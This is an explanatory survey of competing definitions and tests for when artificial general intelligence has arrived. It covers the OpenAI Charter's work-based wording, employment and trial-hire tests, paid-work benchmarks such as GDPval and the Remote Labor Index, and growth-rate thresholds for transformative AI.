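# Competing Definitions of When Artificial General Intelligence Has Arrived

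## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at or above roughly the human level. "General" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing, such as play chess. Researchers, companies and governments all use the term, but they have never agreed on exactly what would count. The disagreement is wide enough that in 2026 some serious people say AGI already exists while others expect it decades from now.

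In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that today's large language models (programs that learn to predict text and can then converse, write code and solve problems) are already AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel in April and May, gives a much later date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. In September, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both declared that AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

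The *Nature* article and the panel judged much the same models by different criteria. A criterion states what to measure and the threshold at which AGI counts as having arrived. Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training, using the same data and definition, still come to very different conclusions. But nobody can tell how much of a dispute is about facts until both sides have said what they mean by AGI.

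### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. His criterion was whether they could replace people in such work, and they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

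Few people noticed the paper, and others coined the phrase separately about five years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin around 2002, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors had considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but it implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel admits that "general" is also flawed, because no real system will ever be good at everything.

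Researchers first used the term "AGI" to distinguish their goal from narrower work in AI. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone doing "narrow" work, some of which later helped to advance machine intelligence.

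"AGI" needed no precise threshold when it only marked a contrast with the AI then in use, which could filter spam or read zip codes and nothing else. Judged by that contrast alone, AGI has already been achieved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived with language models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Most people now want the term to mean more than this, and they usually add a comparison with human beings.

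### Nine choices inside one sentence

A lot of public discussion relies on a definition like "AGI is AI that is as good as humans at most tasks." Anyone who wanted to check a particular system against that definition would first have to make nine decisions.

The range of tasks that AGI is expected to perform has narrowed. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including fixing a car. Later it meant a machine that could do anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable part of that. Each change makes the definition easier to meet, even if the machines stay the same. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a set of tasks picked for economic worth is not general. Going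 back to "everything" does not help much, because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, no standard set of human tasks exists to test against. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting a long list of tasks and still lack whatever the list was meant to capture.

The biggest choice about what to include in a definition of AGI is whether to count physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Chen and colleagues defend leaving the body out of the definition. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who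 dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. This is a good argument about intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether AI could replace the workforce, which includes plumbers and nurses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two questions separately. It leaves physical tasks out of AGI and uses the term "Replacement AI" for systems that could take over the economy's work, including physical tasks.

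A definition that requires AGI to be "as good as humans" has to specify which humans. Language models have outscored most people at mathematics for some time, but Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), thinks that beating randomly chosen people proves little, since employers hire specialists. A scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 compares AI with skilled adults, and puts "competent" AGI at their 50th percentile and "expert" AGI at their 90th. But no human could meet a specialist standard in every occupation, because nobody is both a good tax lawyer and a good radiologist. Chen and colleagues base their case on this point, arguing that if individual people count as generally intelligent without universal mastery, a machine should not need it either. A reader of Todd's essay noted that the human level also depends on the tools and time the tester allows, since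 a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software.

The word "most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the result also depends on how the tester counts. An AI that can do 95% of all office tasks but only half of a family lawyer's would pass a test that pools every task and fail one that checks each occupation separately. The DeepMind scale distinguishes only narrow systems from general ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records a criticism of the scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who instead use five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that people do. Five levels are more informative than two categories, but a definition still has to say which level counts as AGI.

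How often the system must succeed can matter as much as what it can do. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, gives the length of task that GPT-6 can finish on its own as 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but 70 minutes if the rate must be 80%. Errors compound, which explains part of this tenfold drop. A system that gets each of ten successive steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes the whole sequence only about 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues reply to complaints about reliability that people have false memories and biases too. Human error is a good reason not to demand perfection, but an employer choosing between a person and a machine will still compare their error rates.

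A definition based on ability can easily overlook cost. When OpenAI's model o3 did well on a set of abstract visual puzzles, Science News reported a price of about $30 per puzzle in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient mode. Such a result shows that a machine can do the task, but not that anyone would pay for it. Some researchers also count what the system used in training. Joscha Bach, an early user of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet.

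A criterion also has to specify how much the system must do unprompted. Under one reading of the sample sentence, a program qualifies if it answers well whenever a person sets up the question, while a stricter reading requires it to work towards a goal for weeks. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous systems". Pennachin and Goertzel went much further and wanted software that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", in a definition quoted in a 2026 essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence but makes responsible design more urgent.

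A definition of AGI has to settle whether "AI" means one system or the whole field's output. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society uses the case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. A definition also has to settle whether to count the surrounding software, meaning the tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. Some people say that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and lacks only this scaffolding. Todd answers that AGI will not have arrived until someone builds it.

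Finally, a definition has to settle who or what decides that AGI has arrived. The AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test, so the verdict may come from a company, a panel, a benchmark score or a group of scholars. Chen and colleagues weigh evidence in tiers: ordinary conversation, then expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, then revolutionary discoveries. They consider the first two tiers met and the third unnecessary, because few humans make such discoveries. The Forecasting Research Institute has its own panel vote. A panel may lack a company's commercial interest in the answer, but its vote still measures opinion.

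Setting the *Nature* comment and the panel survey side by side shows how far apart these choices can take two criteria.

| Choice | Chen and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work | Economically useful tasks |
| Physical work | Not needed | Not needed |
| Human yardstick | An individual person | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation, at the 2025 standard |
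| Share of tasks | Strong performance in several domains, without universal mastery | At least 90% in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Reliability | Errors acceptable, as in people | No separate figure |
| Cost | Irrelevant | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Autonomy | Not part of intelligence | No separate requirement |
| One system or many | Current large language models as a class | One commercially available system |
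| Judge | The four authors | More than half of the panel |

The two verdicts are compatible. The institute's wording is far more demanding, because AGI would not have arrived if AI could do only 89% of the tasks in even one occupation. But it gives no success rate, so readers have to infer one from the word "outperform".

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Two people could agree on all nine choices and still name different years for AGI's arrival, because a criterion can refer to different stages of a technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. Capability begins when a system first has the ability in question, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment begins when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states are large enough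 to measure.

The gaps between stages can be long. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues therefore imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045. Both could be right, because one is forecasting capability and the other transformation.

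They also warn against assuming that AI will follow electricity's timetable. Companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. However, the ChatGPT figure is mainly evidence about the gap between capability and deployment. Electricity's delay came between adoption and measurable gains, and rapid user growth does not show that AI has closed that gap.

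Capability is the earliest stage and the hardest for outsiders to observe. A company may withhold a system for legal or strategic reasons, and laboratory tests establish narrow skills more easily than broad real-world competence. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by requiring the system to be commercially available, which moves its criterion slightly closer to deployment.

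### Jagged capabilities

The choice of definition matters more than it long seemed to, because AI's capabilities have turned out to be jagged: the same system is far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. Toner writes that if AI had climbed steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, the various definitions might all have been met at about the same time.

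GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench, according to results collected by the AGI Society. The tests do not share a scale, so these scores alone cannot show how the model compares with people. Todd compared models with people directly in early 2026 and found that they knew more languages than any person and were experts at programming tasks that took several hours. Yet almost anyone could beat them at managing a project that took more than a few days, or at learning from experience over several weeks. Newer models have improved on some of these weaknesses, especially on long tasks.

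A jagged system can meet some definitions of AGI and not others because each definition depends on different abilities. A system with superhuman mathematics and programming but poor long-term memory could speed up AI research enormously, yet fail a test of all-round cognitive ability and perhaps be unable to hold down most office jobs. Further progress in its strong areas would bring it closer to meeting only some of the definitions. Toner expects different definitions to be met at widely separated dates, which is one reason she would rather drop the word "AGI". She notes that people have been announcing AGI since at least April 2025, while others still put it a decade or more away.

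The same unevenness applies to danger. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it met any definition of AGI. Some people think a threshold should track danger itself. Critics often call them "doomers", a loose and frequently dismissive label for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The label describes an expectation about the future, not a definition of AGI, and plenty of people who fear such an outcome define AGI by work or mental ability. A more neutral term is "catastrophe-based criterion", meaning a condition that ties AGI to the power to cause a global catastrophe, or to the catastrophe itself. An AI might meet this criterion with a few exceptionally dangerous skills while failing at most ordinary jobs, or might do most office work well without ever coming close to meeting it.

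## Doing most economically valuable work

The best-known work-based definition of AGI comes from the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter dates from April 2018, according to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026.

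OpenAI's Charter attaches to this definition a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares the company's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Holding OpenAI to this promise would require knowing what counts as success, but the Charter contains no test for AGI and doesn't say who would judge.

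### The Charter phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, but OpenAI does not specify how long the system must work alone or how much people may check its work. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post about the company's new legal structure, two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, repeated the rest of the definition but wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". That is a much weaker condition, because simple machines such as dishwashers are automated.

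"Systems" is plural, so no single machine has to do everything. A collection of separate programs, one for tax returns and another for reading X-rays, would satisfy the wording if it covered enough work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes such a patchwork, which it calls "Kludge AI", and argues that it would not have general intelligence because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. The Charter does not require this ability, and its definition is general only in the breadth of work it covers.

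"Outperform humans" means doing more than matching people, but OpenAI does not specify whether the system has to be better, faster or cheaper. A translation program might produce slightly worse text than a professional at a thousandth of the price. Many customers would choose the program, even though a panel of translators would rate the professional's text higher.

On any ordinary reading, "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs. It arguably includes unpaid work too. Looking after one's own children is valuable to the economy, but any calculation based on wages counts it as zero. METR reserves the term AGI for AI that could take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" with an expert's skill, even on complex projects that last for months. This definition settles the questions about physical work, skill and duration, but gives no number for "vast majority".

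OpenAI has also used definitions that do not mention work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profits. A system could be smarter than people and still do little of their work, because it has no hands or the law requires a human signature. OpenAI could therefore reach AGI by one of its definitions years before it does by another.

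### Three other tests based on work

Testing AI by employment is an older idea than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human, with an "employment test" (quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*). Nilsson would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Doing a job acceptably is an easier standard than outperforming humans, but the range of jobs is much wider than in most recent definitions. Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, take examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The examples include paralegal and computer programmer, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor.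 Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied that "humans do all of those things."

Nilsson was less consistent about whether to count jobs or tasks. His test counts jobs, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage from the same paper that refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". Counting tasks can give a very different result from counting jobs. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's aim as a pragmatic goal for the field because they thought human intelligence varies too much for anyone to build a comprehensive and detailed measure of AGI.

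Nilsson also changed the test from whether machines have taken over the jobs to whether they could. MIRI notes that he did this partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggests making the test concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial licence. No single person could pass all the exams, but MIRI argues that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and that a true AGI could train itself much faster.

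Exams are designed for humans, so they don't test abilities that human candidates can be assumed to have. A law exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember a client's name from one week to the next, because people who can pass the exam usually can. AI capabilities are more uneven, so a system may pass the exam without having that ability.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a test that deals with this by replacing the exam with a trial period. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he calls it the "economic Turing test" and says he did not invent it. An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would repeat this over a "market basket" of jobs, much as statisticians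 track inflation with a basket of goods, and set the threshold at around half of all jobs, weighted by money. He says the exact figure does not matter much.

Mann finds the term "AGI" loaded and did not propose his test as a definition of it. He prefers "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society and the economy. The original page for the interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, presents the test as one for AGI and adds that AGI is likely by 2027–2028, but in the conversation Mann gives 2028 as his even-odds date for "some kind of super intelligence". AI would also pass his test before that transformation. Passing establishes that employers would hire the machine, but Mann expects the effects on growth and employment to come more slowly because institutions are hard to change.

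A trial of several months is a good way to test whether a system can learn a company's habits and recover from its own mistakes. Hiding from the employer that the worker is a machine is harder. An agent that answers every message in two seconds at three in the morning is easy to identify, and a machine could pass as a roofer's helper only if it had a body that looked human, which is harder to achieve than doing the job. The employer also sees only the wage, so the test does not measure what the machine costs to run.

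The AI researcher Alex Irpan sets the highest threshold, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), a summary of one of Irpan's posts, reports that in 2020 Irpan gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. In 2024 Irpan moved the 10% date up to 2028 and left the 50% date unchanged. Keeping the same definition let readers see that Irpan's view of the technology had changed. The stated reason was a stronger belief that larger models would solve many hard problems.

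| Test | What it counts | Weighting | Threshold | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Work at which AI outperforms humans | Not stated | "Most" | Not stated |
| Nilsson | Jobs that machines can do acceptably | Not stated | A running fraction | Not stated (exams in MIRI's version) |
| Mann | Jobs for which an employer would hire the machine | Pay | About 50% | Employers |
| Irpan | Work at which AI matches or exceeds humans | Not stated | 95% | Not stated |

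### One workforce, several percentages

Only Mann states how to weight different kinds of work, and a small example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty are manual workers who earn $30,000 a year, and AI can do 10% of their tasks. Thirty are office workers who earn $60,000, and AI can do 90% of their tasks. Twenty are professionals who earn $150,000, and AI can do 60% of their tasks.

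If every worker counts equally, AI can do (50 × 10%) + (30 × 90%) + (20 × 60%) = 44 workers' worth of tasks, or 44%. If workers are weighted by their pay, the tasks AI can do account for $150,000 + $1.62 million + $1.8 million = $3.57 million of the $6.3 million in total wages, or 57%. "Most" usually means more than half, so the same system meets the Charter's definition when workers are weighted by pay but not when they count equally.

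| Method of counting | All work | Without manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, each worker equal | 44% | 78% |
| Share of tasks, by wages | 57% | 71% |
| Share of jobs at least 90% covered, each worker equal | 30% | 60% |
| Share of jobs at least 90% covered, by wages | 29% | 38% |

Leaving out manual work raises every figure and reverses the effect of weighting by wages. The weighting raises the AI's score when manual workers are included, because they earn the least and the AI can help them least. It lowers the score when they are left out, because the AI can do less of professionals' work than of office workers', and professionals earn more. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which jobs are on the list.

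Counting whole jobs is stricter. Only the office workers' jobs, 30% of the total, are at least 90% covered. The result of Mann's test depends on how much of a job a machine must be able to do before employers will hire it. If they require 90%, the system passes for jobs worth 29% of all pay and misses the threshold. If 60% is enough, the professionals' jobs also count, the figure rises to 76%, and transformative AI has arrived by this test. The system fails Irpan's test under every method in the table.

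Even these figures assume that pay is spread evenly over the tasks within a job. If AI can do 60% of a lawyer's tasks, but those are mostly drafting and filing while clients pay mainly for judgement in court, then AI covers much less than 60% of the value. Wage statistics don't break pay down by task, because employers pay for the whole job.

### When the work itself changes

All of these percentages are based on a fixed list of work, but automation changes the list. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts by a pseudonymous engineer on the forum LessWrong, applies this objection to the Charter. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines have since taken over most of that work, but nobody would say that farm machines do most of today's economically valuable work. As food became cheaper, people spent their money on other things and workers moved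 into other jobs. Machines passed the 50% mark long ago if the list of tasks is taken from 1800. The Charter's words "highly autonomous" exclude tractors with drivers but not driverless ones.

The same thing can happen within a few years in a single trade. Mann told his interviewer that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 95% of the company's code, or, put another way, that the company now wrote ten or twenty times as much code. At ten times the output, the remaining 5% is half as much code as people wrote before, and at twenty times it is the same amount. People can therefore write as much code as before even when AI writes 95% of the total, and Mann said that Anthropic was not slowing down its hiring.

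A percentage such as Irpan's 95% is just as ambiguous when applied to a whole economy. It could mean that machines can do 95% of the jobs people hold today, that 95% of people have no work, or that spending on computing is about twenty times the total wage bill.

ParrotRobot proposes revising the definition so that AGI has arrived if AI could still perform more than half of economically valuable work after the economy has adjusted. Wages would then make up far less than half of national income, and AI's income more than half. This definition excludes tractors, since farm machinery accounts for only a small part of national income today.

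A weakness of the repaired test is that its result depends on how customers respond when the price of AI falls. Suppose that AI in the 57% example does its share of the work at a tenth of the human wage. If customers buy the same things as before, spending on AI's share falls from 57 to 5.7 while spending on people stays at 43, which leaves AI with only 12% of the total. If customers buy ten times as much of the cheaper work, AI keeps its 57%, and if they buy a hundred times as much, its share rises to 93%. The machines have the same abilities in all three cases but fail the test in the first and pass it in the other two, so the test measures demand for cheap office work as well as what AI can do. ParrotRobot ties the repair to an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. In the model's simplest form, buyers spend a constant share of income on each task, and half of the tasks is equivalent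 to half of the income, but real customers may not spend that way.

Another forum member, robo, raised a similar objection and preferred to measure value as it stands today. If someone in 1800 could learn what shares of today's economy depend on mechanised farming and on top hats, they would see two tiny numbers and conclude that neither was going to matter. Robo worried about a future where AI does all remote work almost for free while manual labour remains expensive. AGI would then not have arrived under the revised test, even though every office job of the 2020s had gone.

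ParrotRobot accepted that result. In such a world, people would see that AI could not do most of what they did all day and would not call it AGI. A fixed list has its own problem, because fifty years of ordinary software could gradually automate half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

ParrotRobot is probably right about how people would use the word, but robo's measure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether their job is at risk. The two measures apply to different stages. A dated list of tasks can establish capability, while AI's share of work after the economy has adjusted is evidence of transformation. The complaint about fifty years of software is also much weaker if one system has to do everything on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute's criterion takes roughly this approach, requiring a single system to meet a fixed 2025 standard.

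A fixed list goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. A list from 2025 may already include some projects that few people would commission today.

An AI that is better than people at a job might also not end up doing it. Foresight Institute points to the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out for trade between countries. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write ten reports or cook two meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time the AI takes to cook a meal, it could write five reports, whereas a person could write only one in the time they take to cook a meal. As long as the AI's time is limited, it makes sense for people to do the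 cooking. AI could therefore outperform humans at all work, and so easily meet the Charter's definition, while people still did much of that work. Their earnings might not be enough to live on, however. Foresight Institute also quotes the economist Robin Hanson on machines that do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to survive.

Employers take time to switch to AI, even when they would benefit from it. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as a milestone. He gives even odds that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within four years. In most of the futures he considers likely, the smarter AI arrives before the human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, job statistics would still show people doing most of the work well after AI could do it.

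### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers who want an earlier signal than employment figures give AI systems samples of real work and compare the results with those of professionals. The broadest such test is OpenAI's own *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* selected the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. An occupation counted as digital if an AI model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency.

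Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human products without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of the products from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the human's. The most common reason for preferring the human's version was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

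The 47.6% score is for models from 2025, and newer models score much higher. It also does not mean that AI could do 47.6% of the work in these occupations. The score counts ties as successes, but a tie does not show that a model outperformed a human. The test covers occupations selected by total pay but gives each one the same number of tasks, so the overall score does not weight work by wages or headcount. It also excludes non-digital tasks, which make up 40% of the tasks in an occupation that is 60% digital.

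GDPval also leaves out a lot of what makes office work difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues say it does not cover tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each request contains all the necessary background and the model gets one attempt, whereas in a real job much of the effort goes into finding out what the client wants. When the researchers removed some of the background, the models did worse.

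*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used complete freelance projects instead. The index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The fields include architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth about $144,000, an average of at least 25 hours and about $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good.

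When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. GDPval's best result from the same month was about 19 times as high, although both tests measure whether AI's work is as good as a professional's. GDPval mostly involves producing documents from full instructions, while many of the index's projects require the AI to operate design or animation software for hours. Whether AI was close to doing paid work as well as people in late 2025 therefore depended heavily on the type of work.

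The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a summer 2026 update, gives rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) put Fable 5's rate at 16.1%. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, 15.8% amounts to 38 successes. Chance could easily shift that rate by four or five percentage points, but it could not produce a sixfold rise.

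Some of the rise is due to a better setup. The agents in the 2026 runs had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. This is closer to how companies use AI, so the newer scores are fairer, but they don't show how much of the rise came from better models. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt used the full budget, the 240 attempts would cost $36,000, or about $950 per success, compared with an average of $600 for a human professional. Most attempts probably cost less, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 successful ones.

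Flaws in AI work are not easy to find. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, for which its results agreed with those of human evaluators. For GPT-5.5, however, the judge reported a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the project in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at doing so. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can be used to track progress, but not to establish whether AI has crossed a threshold such as "most".

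The center also found that, unlike in programming, AI does not fail more often on projects that take people longer. Fable 5 and its rivals could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The length of the software tasks AI can complete is therefore a poor guide to how much of the wider economy it can handle.

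A perfect score on these tests would not be enough to meet the Charter's definition. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, which reviews both tests and a newer one, APEX-Agents, notes that their tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Epoch AI would take high scores to mean that people in digital professions had begun to delegate tasks to AI, as programmers already do, but not that AI could replace them entirely. The tests also contain no manual work, which employs half of the people in the example above.

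Attempts to measure the rest are much less systematic. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin surveys some of them, including simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These are closer to a job than any set of finished files, but they are single cases that nobody can turn into a percentage of the economy. Wiblin considers the nature of the gap between clean tasks and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

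## Thresholds in profit, growth and wages

Some people define the arrival of AGI as the point when AI has visibly changed the economy. Their criteria are based on economic growth, workers' share of national income or one company's profits. Statisticians and accountants already publish most of these figures, so nobody has to design an exam or appoint a panel of judges. But all of these figures depend on much more than what AI can do.

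### From industrial revolution to growth rate

The best-known term for AI defined by its effects is "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. The definition therefore didn't require a machine to be conscious or to do everything a person can. AI that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might still qualify.

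Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. The second is to drive the transition itself, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon. The third is to be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of world wages. This is a work-based test much like Nilsson's or Mann's, and AI could meet it before the economy had changed.

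Readers often took the term to mean something much smaller than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". His chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history shows a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than any due to the Black Death, the world wars, or the later "revolutions" in industry. Muehlhauser also says that a forecast can be met before an effect on this scale has happened, as long as the effect is more or less locked in by the forecast date. That makes the date of arrival very hard to observe.

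Neither of Karnofsky's versions gives a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the usual figure to a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, who used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Growth has risen tenfold before. On the estimates Davidson uses, it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise is therefore a reasonable way to quantify "another industrial revolution". The precedent looks weaker in percentage points, since the last tenfold rise added less than 3 points and a rise from 3% to 30% would add 27.

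Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens this definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Without this condition, an economy that lost 40% of its output in a war and then grew by 50% would qualify, even though it was still 10% below its old peak.

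Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a lower threshold in a 2025 interview (Patel's *Satya Nadella*). He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth, and most of the gains should go to the industries that use AI rather than to technology companies. He dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

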